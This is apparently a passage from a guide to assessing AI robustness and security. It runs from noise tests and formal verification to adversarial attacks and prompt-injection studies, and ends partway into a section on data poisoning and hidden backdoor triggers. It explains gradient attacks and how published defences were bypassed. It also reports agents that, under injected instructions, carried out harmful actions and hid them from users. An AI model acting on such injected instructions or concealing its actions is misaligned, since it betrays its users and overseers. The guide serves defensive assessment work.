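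The assessor should compare the flags scan by scan. If noise removes the flag from 30 of 1,000 urgent scans and adds it to 25 others, the detection rate falls by only half a percentage point, even though the result changed for 55 patients.

For text, ISO/IEC suggest swapping neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or adding a random web address to a social media post. Some tests instead specify which way the output may move. For example, adding a positive phrase to a text shouldn't make a system that rates sentiment much less confident that the text is positive.

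The assessor has to be sure that altering the input does not change the correct answer. AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), the Spanish agency's robustness guide, describes testing a system that detects false complaints by making random changes to 5% of the words in each complaint. The same test on a radiology report could remove the "no" from "no collapsed lung", and the system would then be right to change its output. In an image, heavy blur can hide the thin line that marks a collapsed lung. People should therefore check a sample of the altered inputs.

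A metamorphic test also can't show that the original output was right. A tool that never flags anything would pass every time, so the assessor needs to measure the detection rate as well.

The same comparison works when the provider moves a model to different hardware. The new hardware may round numbers differently, which can change a score close to the threshold. The draft recommends checking that the system still meets the thresholds it met before the move.

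### Breaking parts of the system on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to see how the rest of the system responds. The assessor might cut off the image feed, send half a file, fill the server's disk or make the model take ten minutes to answer. *Statement 28*, part of the Australian government's AI standard, requires agencies to use fault injection and to test under heavy load and over long periods.

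The provider first has to specify how the system should respond to a disturbance. For the X-ray tool, a reasonable rule is that a scan the model can't process stays in the ordinary queue with a visible "not analysed" label. Without the label, staff might assume that the tool had found nothing urgent. If the feed silently lost 1% of scans, about 20 urgent findings a year would never reach the model, including 18 that it would have flagged.

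The EU's AI Act mentions fail-safe plans, under which a system safely stops operating when something is wrong. The X-ray tool could reject scans that are too poor to read and pass them to a radiologist. The assessor then needs to count the rejected scans. If the tool rejected 100 of 800 urgent portable scans and flagged 640 of the other 700, its provider could advertise a detection rate of 91%, although the tool flagged only 80% of all urgent portable scans. Rejecting scans is useful if a radiologist reads them promptly, but it doesn't make the tool more accurate.

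### What 300 trials without a failure show

A test in which nothing goes wrong doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n**

For 300 trials, the bound is 0.99%. If the tool failed in 1% of trials, it would complete 300 trials without a failure only about 4.9% of the time.

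For the X-ray tool, the assessor could draw 300 urgent scans at random from those the tool flags, add noise to each at a level drawn at random from those found in service, and count a failure whenever the tool no longer flags the scan. The hospital's tool flags 1,820 urgent scans a year, so a failure rate of 1% would mean about 18 more missed urgent scans a year. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

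The bound assumes that the trials are independent. Ten noisy copies of each of 30 scans would make 300 runs but cover only 30 patients, and if the tool handles one copy of a scan correctly, it will probably handle the other nine correctly too.

The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the sample. About 112 of the 300 scans would be portable, so for portable scans alone the upper bound is 2.6%. A fault that affects one scan in a thousand has only a 26% chance of appearing in the sample.

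Passing a test is weaker evidence of stability if the provider adjusts and retests the tool after each failure. A tool that still fails 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The assessor should therefore ask how many tests the provider ran.

To show in this way that a failure rate is below one in a million, an assessor would need about 3 million trials without a failure. ISO/IEC's draft describes methods that need fewer trials because they concentrate on the parts of the input space where failures are more likely.

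### Proving a property for every input in a region

Random trials always leave some inputs untested, but formal verification uses mathematics to cover every input in a stated region. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the second part of the 24029 series, covers how to choose and use these methods over a system's life. The assessor describes the network mathematically, states the required property and runs a program called a verifier. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

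The property is often stability, meaning the output stays the same when the input changes. ISO/IEC's 2022 draft of the same part distinguishes local properties, which concern changes to one input, from global properties, which concern all possible inputs. Local properties are easier to state, but a proof for one patient's scan doesn't apply to another patient's. AESIA's guide recommends extensive local tests to find areas where the system is weak.

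A tiny network shows how a proof works. It has two inputs and uses the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

**f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)**

Suppose the network raises a flag when f is above zero. At (1, 1), the score is 2 − 1 = 1, so it does. Interval bounds show whether the flag survives if each input changes by up to 0.2:

1. Both x₁ and x₂ lie between 0.8 and 1.2.
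2. These values are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
3. The score is lowest when x₁ is as small as possible and x₂ as large as possible, which gives 2 × 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.4.

The score is therefore at least 0.4 for every input in the region, which proves that the flag stays. If each input can change by up to 0.4, the lowest score is 2 × 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.2, so the point (0.6, 1.4) is a counterexample. For changes of up to ε, where ε is at most 1, the lowest score is 1 − 3ε, so the flag stays if ε is below one-third.

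Random trials could easily miss a failure here. With changes of up to 0.35, the score can fall to −0.05, but it is negative in only about 0.13% of the region. An assessor who tried 300 random points would have a 68% chance of finding no negative scores.

### Why a verifier can fail to prove a true property

The bounds in this example are exact, but in larger networks they are usually too wide. Consider a function that uses the same input twice:

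**h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.1**

The value of h is always 0.1. But if x lies between 0.8 and 1.2, interval bounds put each ReLU term between 0.8 and 1.2, so their difference can range from −0.4 to 0.4. The lower bound on h is then −0.3, and the verifier can't prove that h is positive. The calculation ignores that the two terms are always equal.

In a real network, thousands of units depend on the same pixels, and each layer loosens the bounds further. After many layers, the bounds can be so wide that they allow any answer, even if the network is stable. The result is then inconclusive and isn't evidence that the network is unsafe.

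Some verifiers deal with this by using bounds that track how each unit depends on the input, so the two terms in h would cancel. Many also split the problem into cases. If the assessor cuts the range of x into five pieces, each 0.08 wide, the lower bound in every piece is 0.02, and the proof succeeds. In larger networks, verifiers often split on whether each ReLU receives a positive or a negative number. With 30 undecided ReLUs there are about a billion combinations. Verifiers can rule out many of them together, but the time needed still grows quickly with the number of undecided ReLUs.

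In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how much splitting helps. One set of problems used networks with 300 ReLU units that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. On these problems, a deliberately simple tool that calculated good bounds but didn't split proved 54 properties, while the best tools proved 139.

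### What current verifiers can handle

The competition gave 13 tools the same problems on hardware of equal cost. A selection of the results shows that size is only part of what makes a network hard to verify:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Best tool's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | All 186 properties settled |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | All 200 proved |
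| Image classifiers for 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 settled |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | All 32 settled |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | All 18 proved |

"Settled" means the tool found a proof or a counterexample. VGG-16 was the largest network, but some of its properties allowed only a single pixel to change. The lattice networks were also large, but they have only two inputs. By contrast, no tool proved any of the 45 properties of traffic-sign networks with fewer than 2 million parameters, although the best tool found counterexamples to 36. Large language models have billions of parameters, far more than any network in the competition.

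A tool called ACT proved all 200 properties in a test set for vision transformers, which are image networks related to language models. The next best tool proved 123. ACT's result needs some caution because it gave ten incorrect results on other sets, and this set would reveal few false proofs, since its organisers had removed most cases with a counterexample.

ACT wasn't unusual in this. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or invalid counterexample, and the tool in fourth place gave 94. The winner made one error, on networks built to contain hidden counterexamples. The runner-up made none, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. An assessor should therefore run a second verifier or ask for a proof that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

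Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this may reduce accuracy. One network for sorting small images into ten categories classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, a verifier could prove that the answer was both correct and stable if every pixel changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 levels classified 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove that 35.5% of its answers were both correct and stable. Across six networks trained in this way, the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 5% of the images.

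### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a weaker kind of guarantee, but it works for networks that are too large to verify. The assessor doesn't analyse the network's calculations, only its answers to noisy inputs:

1. Make many copies of the scan and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give the most common answer as the output.

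If the model gives that answer with probability p, which must be above 50%, the combined output can't change as long as the total change to the scan is smaller than:

**R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)**

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5, R is about 1.16. More noise gives a larger radius if the model's predictions stay equally consistent, but they usually become less consistent as noise increases.

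The zero-failure bound gives an estimate of p. If the model flags all 300 noisy copies of a scan, p is at least 0.99 at 95% confidence. The copies can all come from one scan here because the guarantee covers only that scan. A radius of 2 would require p to be at least 0.99997, which would take about 95,000 copies to show.

The radius measures the total change to the image as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. Suppose a scan has a million pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. A radius of 1.16 would allow one pixel to go from black to white. But if the change were spread evenly, each pixel could change by only 0.00116, less than a third of one step on a 255-step grey scale.

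The guarantee applies to the combined output, so the hospital would have to use smoothing in practice and not just in the test. It would run the model 30 million times a year, 300 times for each of its 100,000 scans. Noise with σ = 0.5 would also hide the faint signs of a collapsed lung. The provider could use less noise, but the radius would shrink.

### Are mathematically small changes a good stand-in for real ones?

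Critics often object that these proofs cover changes too small to matter in practice. One set of problems in the competition concerned slight movements of a robot's camera. Its proposers give examples of a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 of a degree, far less than any real robot's camera would move.

A more basic problem is that differences in pixel values don't match the differences people see. If a patient shifts slightly, the edge of every rib moves, and the pixels there may change by dozens of grey levels. The two scans look almost the same to a radiologist, but a proof that allows changes of up to 2 grey levels per pixel doesn't cover the second scan. It also doesn't cover the move from fixed to portable machines.

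The objection is weaker when each input has a physical meaning. The aircraft networks take five numbers that describe the aircraft's situation, so a verifier can check realistic ranges. The aerospace company Collins supplied networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings. Some of the properties tested on them let 2 to 16 readings change by 5% to 40%, which could represent a real sensor fault. Seven tools settled all 62 properties in that set.

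Researchers can put a second network in front of an image classifier to generate realistic changes, and verify the two networks together. The competition included a classifier of handwritten digits with a generator that slants them. Six tools settled all 72 properties, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to 8. The proofs cover only the slants that the generator can produce, so an assessor has to check that the generator imitates real handwriting well.

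Verifying text classifiers presents a similar difficulty. One set of tests used small classifiers that receive each sentence as 30 numbers. For each sentence, researchers generated variants with the same meaning and drew a box around their numbers, and the verifier had to account for every point in the box. The best tools found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 boxes, but a point inside a box may not match any sentence that a person could write.

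For the X-ray tool, tests with noise and blur at measured levels are therefore more useful than a proof of stability under changes of up to one or two grey levels. The proof would still rule out adversarial inputs within that limit.

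## Testing with deliberately crafted inputs

Proofs of stability are unavailable or too narrow for most systems, so to learn what an attacker could achieve, an assessor has to search for inputs that make the system fail. Testing with random noise is a poor substitute, because attackers choose their inputs deliberately.

An adversarial input is usually an ordinary case that an attacker has altered slightly. Nolte and colleagues read the EU's AI Act as treating resistance to such inputs as cybersecurity rather than robustness, because the cause is deliberate. The claim written for the X-ray tool excludes deliberate attacks, so the hospital would need a separate claim to cover them.

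### Searching for the worst permitted change

Let x be a scan, y its correct answer, f the model, δ a change to the scan and L the loss function, the same measure of error that developers use in training. The assessor looks for:

**the δ in Δ that maximises L(f(x + δ), y)**

Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example any change that alters no pixel by more than 2 grey levels out of 255. Every change in Δ must leave the correct answer unchanged. The search keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss, whereas training adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

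Suppose the tool flags 95 of 100 urgent scans, and the search finds permitted changes that remove the flag from 57 of those 95. The tool then detects 38% of urgent scans under attack. The true figure may be lower, since a better search might remove more flags.

### How the search works

An attacker who has the model's parameters can use calculus to work out which way to change each input. The two-input network from the discussion of proofs has the score 2·ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) and raises a flag at (1, 1). Near that point, the score rises by 2 for each unit of x₁ and falls by 1 for each unit of x₂, and these two slopes make up the gradient. An attacker who can move each input by up to 0.35 therefore lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by 0.35. The score drops to 1.3 − 1.35 = −0.05 and the flag disappears. This takes one calculation, whereas 300 random trials would probably have missed the failure.

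In a real network the slopes change as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps, recalculates the slopes after each one, and returns any pixel that has passed the limit to the limit. The search can get stuck, so a careful tester repeats it from several random starting points. A test report should give the number of steps and restarts.

An attacker without the parameters can submit altered scans and watch the results. If the tool returns a score, the attacker can make small trial changes to learn roughly which alterations move the score in the desired direction. If it returns only a flag, each query gives less information, so the attacker needs more queries. The report should therefore state how many queries the tester made per scan.

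Attackers can also search for attacks that work on a model they do have and try them on the target, which is called transfer. It works because models often share weaknesses, but its success depends heavily on the starting model. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, took 2,679 attacks that had each worked on at least one of 13 language models and tried them on all 13. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest, never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5, so withstanding attacks taken from a weak model is little evidence of robustness.

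Gradients are less useful for text, because an attacker can't change a word by a small amount. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), one well-known gradient method needs 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise about 20 word fragments. Testers of language models now mostly use another language model to write candidate attacks and revise them based on their scores.

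### What an attack success rate leaves out

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their goal. In the X-ray example, it is 60% if the tester counts only the 95 scans that the tool flagged before the attack, and 62% if the tester also counts the five that the tool had already missed.

Attack success rates often differ widely depending on what is counted. In the competition behind Dziemian and colleagues' data, people made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios (35%).

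*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing such rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must validly measure its quantity. Researchers often break the first condition by giving one attack a single try and counting the best of many tries for another. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

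For the X-ray tool, a success rate of 60% would mean something only alongside details like these:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An attacker who has a copy of the model and can alter scans in the image feed by up to 2 grey levels per pixel |
| Budget | 100 gradient steps from each of 10 starting points per scan |
| Scoring rule | The flag disappears from a scan that two radiologists consider urgent |
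| Denominator | Urgent scans that the tool flagged before the attack |

The rate for the same tool might be 20% with a budget of one step and 100% with a limit of 8 grey levels.

### Why attackers must know the defence

Researchers who work on images learned this over several years of failed defences. Nasr and colleagues recount that other researchers regularly used variants of simple, known attacks to break defences published at leading conferences. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images.

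Many defences had only stopped the test from working. Suppose a provider rounds the brightness of every pixel before the model receives the image. Tiny changes then usually have no effect on the score, so the slopes are zero and a gradient search has no direction to follow. The search fails and the defence looks perfect, but the harmful images still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the slopes without it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this problem "obfuscated gradients" in 2018.

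Models held up better when developers generated new attacks against them throughout training and trained them to resist those attacks. According to Nasr and colleagues, this gives meaningful robustness, but only to the kinds of change that the developers used in those attacks.

The failures led researchers to standardise their tests. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a set of gradient-based and query-only attacks. Researchers had already used AutoAttack to recheck published robustness figures, and almost all came out lower. The leaderboard's organisers still invite attacks designed for particular models, since developers might otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack.

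*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that the accuracy of nearly all image models without robustness training falls below 10% under AutoAttack. The paper uses weaker attacks for its main comparison, because almost every model fails against AutoAttack and the results can't be used to rank them.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the usual limit on changes to an image, 8 grey levels per pixel, is unrealistically large. Even simple detectors caught nearly all of the altered images, so the paper concludes that an attacker would seldom succeed in practice. That may be true of an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. But AutoAttack doesn't try to avoid detection, and the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested failed against attacks designed to do so.

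### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a language model do something its developer has prohibited. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email. The user may never see these instructions.

Suppose the hospital's language model, which rewrites radiology reports for patients, also reads each patient's referral letter. An attacker could hide text in a letter telling the model to leave out an urgent finding, without needing to break into the hospital's network.

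*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public competition to attack AI agents, which are language models that can use tools. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. Hidden instructions worked in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. The organisers then replayed strong attacks selected from the competition. One attack was enough to make a model break its rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten were enough in nearly all scenarios for most models.

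Dziemian and colleagues' competition, with 464 participants, covered only hidden instructions and had a stricter scoring rule. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user a final answer that concealed it. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are lower than those of the 2025 competition, but the models, scenarios and scoring all differed, so the drop doesn't show how much the models had improved.

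### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues tested whether published defences for language models had the same flaw as the image defences. They chose 12, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks or generic searches with small budgets. For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work, adapted it and gave it ample computing power. They also checked the successful attacks by hand.

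Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time:

- Two defences, one that marks trusted text with special symbols and one that repeats the user's instructions after the untrusted material, had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.
- A model trained to ignore hidden instructions went from 2% to 96%.
- Of four filters that screen for suspicious text, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71%.
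- A defence that relies on a secret check failed 76% of the time against attackers who didn't know how it worked and 95% against attackers who did.

The last result shows that secrecy was worth about 19 percentage points. A provider can't count on keeping that advantage, since employees leave and documents leak.

The study doesn't rank the 12 defences, because the researchers tested each on its own benchmark. It also doesn't measure the resources an attack needs, since they deliberately set no tight limit on them. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters may still be worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

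### Results on current models

By autumn 2026, developers had largely learned to defend against the attacks from these competitions. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that such attacks succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents, which share notes and make up to 320 attempts per scenario between them.

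Each of their 100 scenarios hides an instruction to take a harmless but irrelevant action, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. A model that merely recognises dangerous requests gets no credit for that here. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded:

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
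|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 99% | 99% |

An assessor who had used only the weaker attacker would have recorded no successes against Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios. The usual calculation would then put the success rate below 3% with 95% confidence, but that bound holds only for the attacker tested. The stronger attacker had a 13% success rate with the same number of attempts.

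These figures apply to models rather than finished products, because the researchers had switched off the Gemini models' external safeguards. For a system about to go into use, Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) instead recommends reproducing its tools, filters and memory in the test. A hospital should follow that advice, but a provider also needs to know how the model behaves when a filter fails.

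A result of zero can also mean that the attacker's training failed. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write hidden instructions by rewarding it for each success. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of working, 99% of batches of ten contain no success, and so no reward for the attacker to learn from. Two earlier training methods scored 0% against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra for this reason. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker on easier models first, and within ten attempts it succeeded in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. It also succeeded in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna, which was not used in its training.

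Averages can hide a model's weak points here too. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested instructions hidden in documents that models use to write compliance paperwork. The instructions worked 10.7% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5 and more than 83% of the time on three small open models. On GPT-4o they worked 55.8% of the time on average, but those meant to make it falsify content always worked.

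More capable models aren't reliably safer. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time on GPT-5 but only 8.4% on the smaller GPT-5-Nano. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 also succeeded 8.4% of the time, but its score on the user's task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. An assessor who counted only successful attacks would miss that drop.

Developers' own figures are most useful for comparing versions of their models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing models from different companies is harder. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that the automated attacker in its tests had been trained against Claude models, which could distort the results for other companies' models.

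### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

For p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so an attacker who can send the hospital 100 letters is more likely than not to succeed at least once, even though the model resists 99% of attempts. To keep the attacker's chance below 5% over 100 letters, p would have to be at most about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. An assessor would need about 5,800 independent attempts without a success to show this at 95% confidence.

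Real attempts are seldom independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that an automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the formula would predict 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose the chance of success per attempt is 2% in half of the scenarios and zero in the rest. The average is 1%, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds in only 43% of scenarios, because repetition doesn't help in the half where the chance is zero. Yin and colleagues' results against GPT-5.6-Terra fit this pattern. A single attempt succeeded 18.3% of the time, which would give a success rate of 87% over ten independent attempts, but the actual rate was 45.0%.

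The outcomes of repeated attempts can be closer to independent on a weak model. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), a small open model obeyed a hidden instruction at least once 99.6% of the time when given ten varied attempts, and 93.6% of the time when given the same text ten times.

Attackers who learn from their failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Kurakin and colleagues' swarm broke Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts. At a constant rate it would have reached about 26% by 320 attempts, but it reached 34%. Some of that difference may be chance, because there were only 100 scenarios.

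An assessor should measure how often attacks succeed within 1, 10 and 100 attempts, instead of extrapolating from one, and should test each way people use the system separately. According to VentureBeat, prompt injection never worked on Claude Opus 4.6 in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the success rate rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

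### Errors in grading

Hundreds of thousands of attempts are too many for people to read, so testers often use another language model to decide which ones succeeded. When real successes are rare, small grading errors can greatly distort the measured success rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attacks succeed, and the grading model correctly identifies 90 of them but also counts 2% of the failures as successes. The total will be 288 successes, of which 198 are false, giving a measured success rate of 2.9% instead of 1%.

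Automated attackers can make grading errors worse, because a search guided by the grader's scores may find texts that the grader wrongly counts as successful attacks. A simple program can check whether an agent deleted a file, but not whether an answer is harmful. In *INFUSE*, a language model counted 19.6% of attacks as successful, whereas fixed checks counted 15.4%.

A panel of graders reduces the problem. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five models from different companies agreed. Its strongest attack worked on 8.5% of harmful requests for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5. An earlier version of the study required only a majority of three graders and reported 11.5% and 6.1%. The stricter rule may account for much of the difference.

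Most of the remaining gap between the two models came from how often they replied. Opus 4.8 replied to 91% of attempts and Fable 5 to 56%. Among answered prompts, the attack worked 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 9.7% on Fable 5. The overall rates are the right comparison if failing to reply is a safeguard that users will also encounter, but the rates among answered prompts are more informative if a provider plans to relax it.

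Human graders also need checking. In a pilot of its testing programme, NIST (2025) asked people whether chatbots had broken set rules. Before the graders agreed on how to apply the question, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not decide 111 times. The calibrated set contained 49 yes and 218 no answers, so the share of yes among clear answers fell from 29% to 18%.

### Human and automated attackers

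Red teaming means having people or programs attack a system with its owner's permission. In 2025, people were still better at it. On a selection of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while their more than 500 human participants succeeded every time, though a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded.

Kurakin and colleagues' results suggest that automated attackers have since caught up with human attackers, at least on the most resistant models. But the comparison isn't quite fair to people, because the human attacks that now work less than 1% of the time were written for other models and replayed, whereas the swarm adapted to its target. Skilled people with a few weeks to study Gemini 4 Argon might also find successful attacks.

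An assessor with a limited budget could run the automated attacker first, since it can make thousands of attempts overnight, and then give human testers its near misses and a full description of the defences. Testers who know the hospital may also think of aims that a general-purpose attacker would not cover, such as swapping "left lung" for "right lung" in a patient's letter.

### Do these attacks happen outside the laboratory?

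Test attackers can have unusual advantages. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' study could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so the researchers describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. Google DeepMind (2026) monitored a million tasks by coding agents and found that most flagged events didn't come from attackers. The agents had often misunderstood the user or been too eager to finish the job.

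The objection is strong for the X-ray tool. Anyone who can alter pixels in the hospital's image feed can probably delete the scan instead, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Subtle changes would mainly help an attacker who needed to avoid notice.

It is weaker for language models, where attacks take little effort and people do attempt them. Kurakin and colleagues mention researchers who hid instructions in their papers to get favourable reviews from AI reviewers. In November 2026, a well-known hacker published the full hidden instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, little more than two hours after the release of Claude Fable 5.2. *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives their length as 953,659 characters, about 30 times the length of the version Anthropic had published.

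Such incidents prove that attackers are active, but not that they cause serious harm. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from the model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information, according to SecurityWeek. The dispute is again about the scoring rule, because an attacker may succeed in getting a forbidden answer that is of no use to a criminal.

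A lack of complaints is weak evidence that no attack has succeeded. Most of the successful attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' competition left no sign in the agent's final answer, because the rules required concealment. A patient whose letter omits a collapsed lung has no way of knowing that the original report mentioned one.

Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes prompt injection as an ongoing problem. The hospital should therefore repeat its tests when the model changes or stronger attacks become available. It should also test how the language model handles hidden instructions before it pays for pixel-attack tests on the X-ray tool, because anyone who can send a referral letter could put hidden instructions in it.

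## Checking whether data, models or software have been tampered with

As well as giving the X-ray tool adversarial inputs, an attacker can alter the tool itself by changing its training data, its model file or the software around them. A single altered file can affect every hospital that installs it. Before looking for tampering, the assessor needs a map of the whole system and a list of people who might attack it. The assessor can use the same map to plan the tests with crafted inputs and the checks for theft and outages.

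### Mapping the system and its attackers

The assessor starts by listing the assets, meaning anything an attacker might want to read, alter or disable. For the X-ray tool, these include the training scans and their labels, the free image-recognition component, the model file, the image feed, the queue software and the staff accounts. The flagging threshold needs its own entry, because someone could suppress flags by raising it, without changing the model.

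Next, the assessor maps how data move between the assets and marks the trust boundaries, where data pass from one party's control to another's. Scans cross a boundary on their way from the training hospitals to the provider. The model file crosses another when the provider sends it to the new hospital, which can't see what happened to the file before it arrived.

The assessor then lists plausible attackers and works out what each could tamper with. An employee who labels scans for the provider could change the labels but not the hospital's queue software. A stranger could publish a tampered version of the free component without breaking into either organisation.

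A public catalogue helps the assessor find routes that this exercise has missed. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a collection of techniques for attacking AI systems, drawn from real attacks and researchers' demonstrations. ATLAS groups the techniques by the attacker's immediate aim, such as gaining access or avoiding detection. MITRE (2026) reports that one project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies to the collection. But ATLAS can't include attacks that nobody has reported.

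In *SAFE-AI*, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) connect ATLAS to the security controls that US federal agencies already use. They divide a system into its environment (such as networks and storage), software platform, models and data. For each threat, they list the relevant controls from a NIST catalogue and describe the risk that remains. Against data poisoning, for example, they list controls that protect network boundaries, monitor the system and validate inputs. They warn that these may still fail if the trusted data used for comparison are incomplete or unrepresentative.

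The SAFE-AI row for model poisoning lists only one control, on the supply chain, although the accompanying text also recommends restricting access and testing continually. An assessor therefore shouldn't treat each row as a complete checklist.

For the X-ray tool, part of the result might look like this:

| Route | ATLAS technique | Existing control | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee of the provider changes labels | Poison Training Data | Limits on who can edit labels | Compare the edit log with approved corrections |
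| A stranger publishes a tampered component | ML Supply Chain Compromise | Approval of outside software | Trace the file to its publisher and scan it |
| Someone with a stolen password replaces the model file | Valid Accounts | Restricted administrator accounts | Compare the file with the provider's original |
| Someone alters reports that the provider uses for retraining | Poison Training Data | Limits on access to patient records | Review new data before training |

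If another company hosts the tool, the assessor also has to find out who operates each control. The hosting company might update the servers while the hospital manages staff accounts, and each could wrongly assume the other reviews the logs.

### How poisoning and hidden triggers work

Some poisoning makes a model perform worse, which an ordinary test may reveal. A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor, is harder to find because the model behaves normally until its input contains a feature the attacker chose.

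An attacker could add a small mark to some urgent training scans and label them normal. The model would then learn to associate the mark with a normal scan, just as the pneumonia networks learned to use differences between institutions. Once the tool is in use, anyone who can add the mark to a scan can stop the tool from flagging that scan. This can be harder for developers to notice than an accidental shortcut, which appears in ordinary scans, because an attacker can choose a mark that never does.

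The model may be poisoned even if the provider's own data is clean. If the free image-recognition component already contains a trigger, the trigger may survive when the provider trains that component on X-rays.

### The 250-document study

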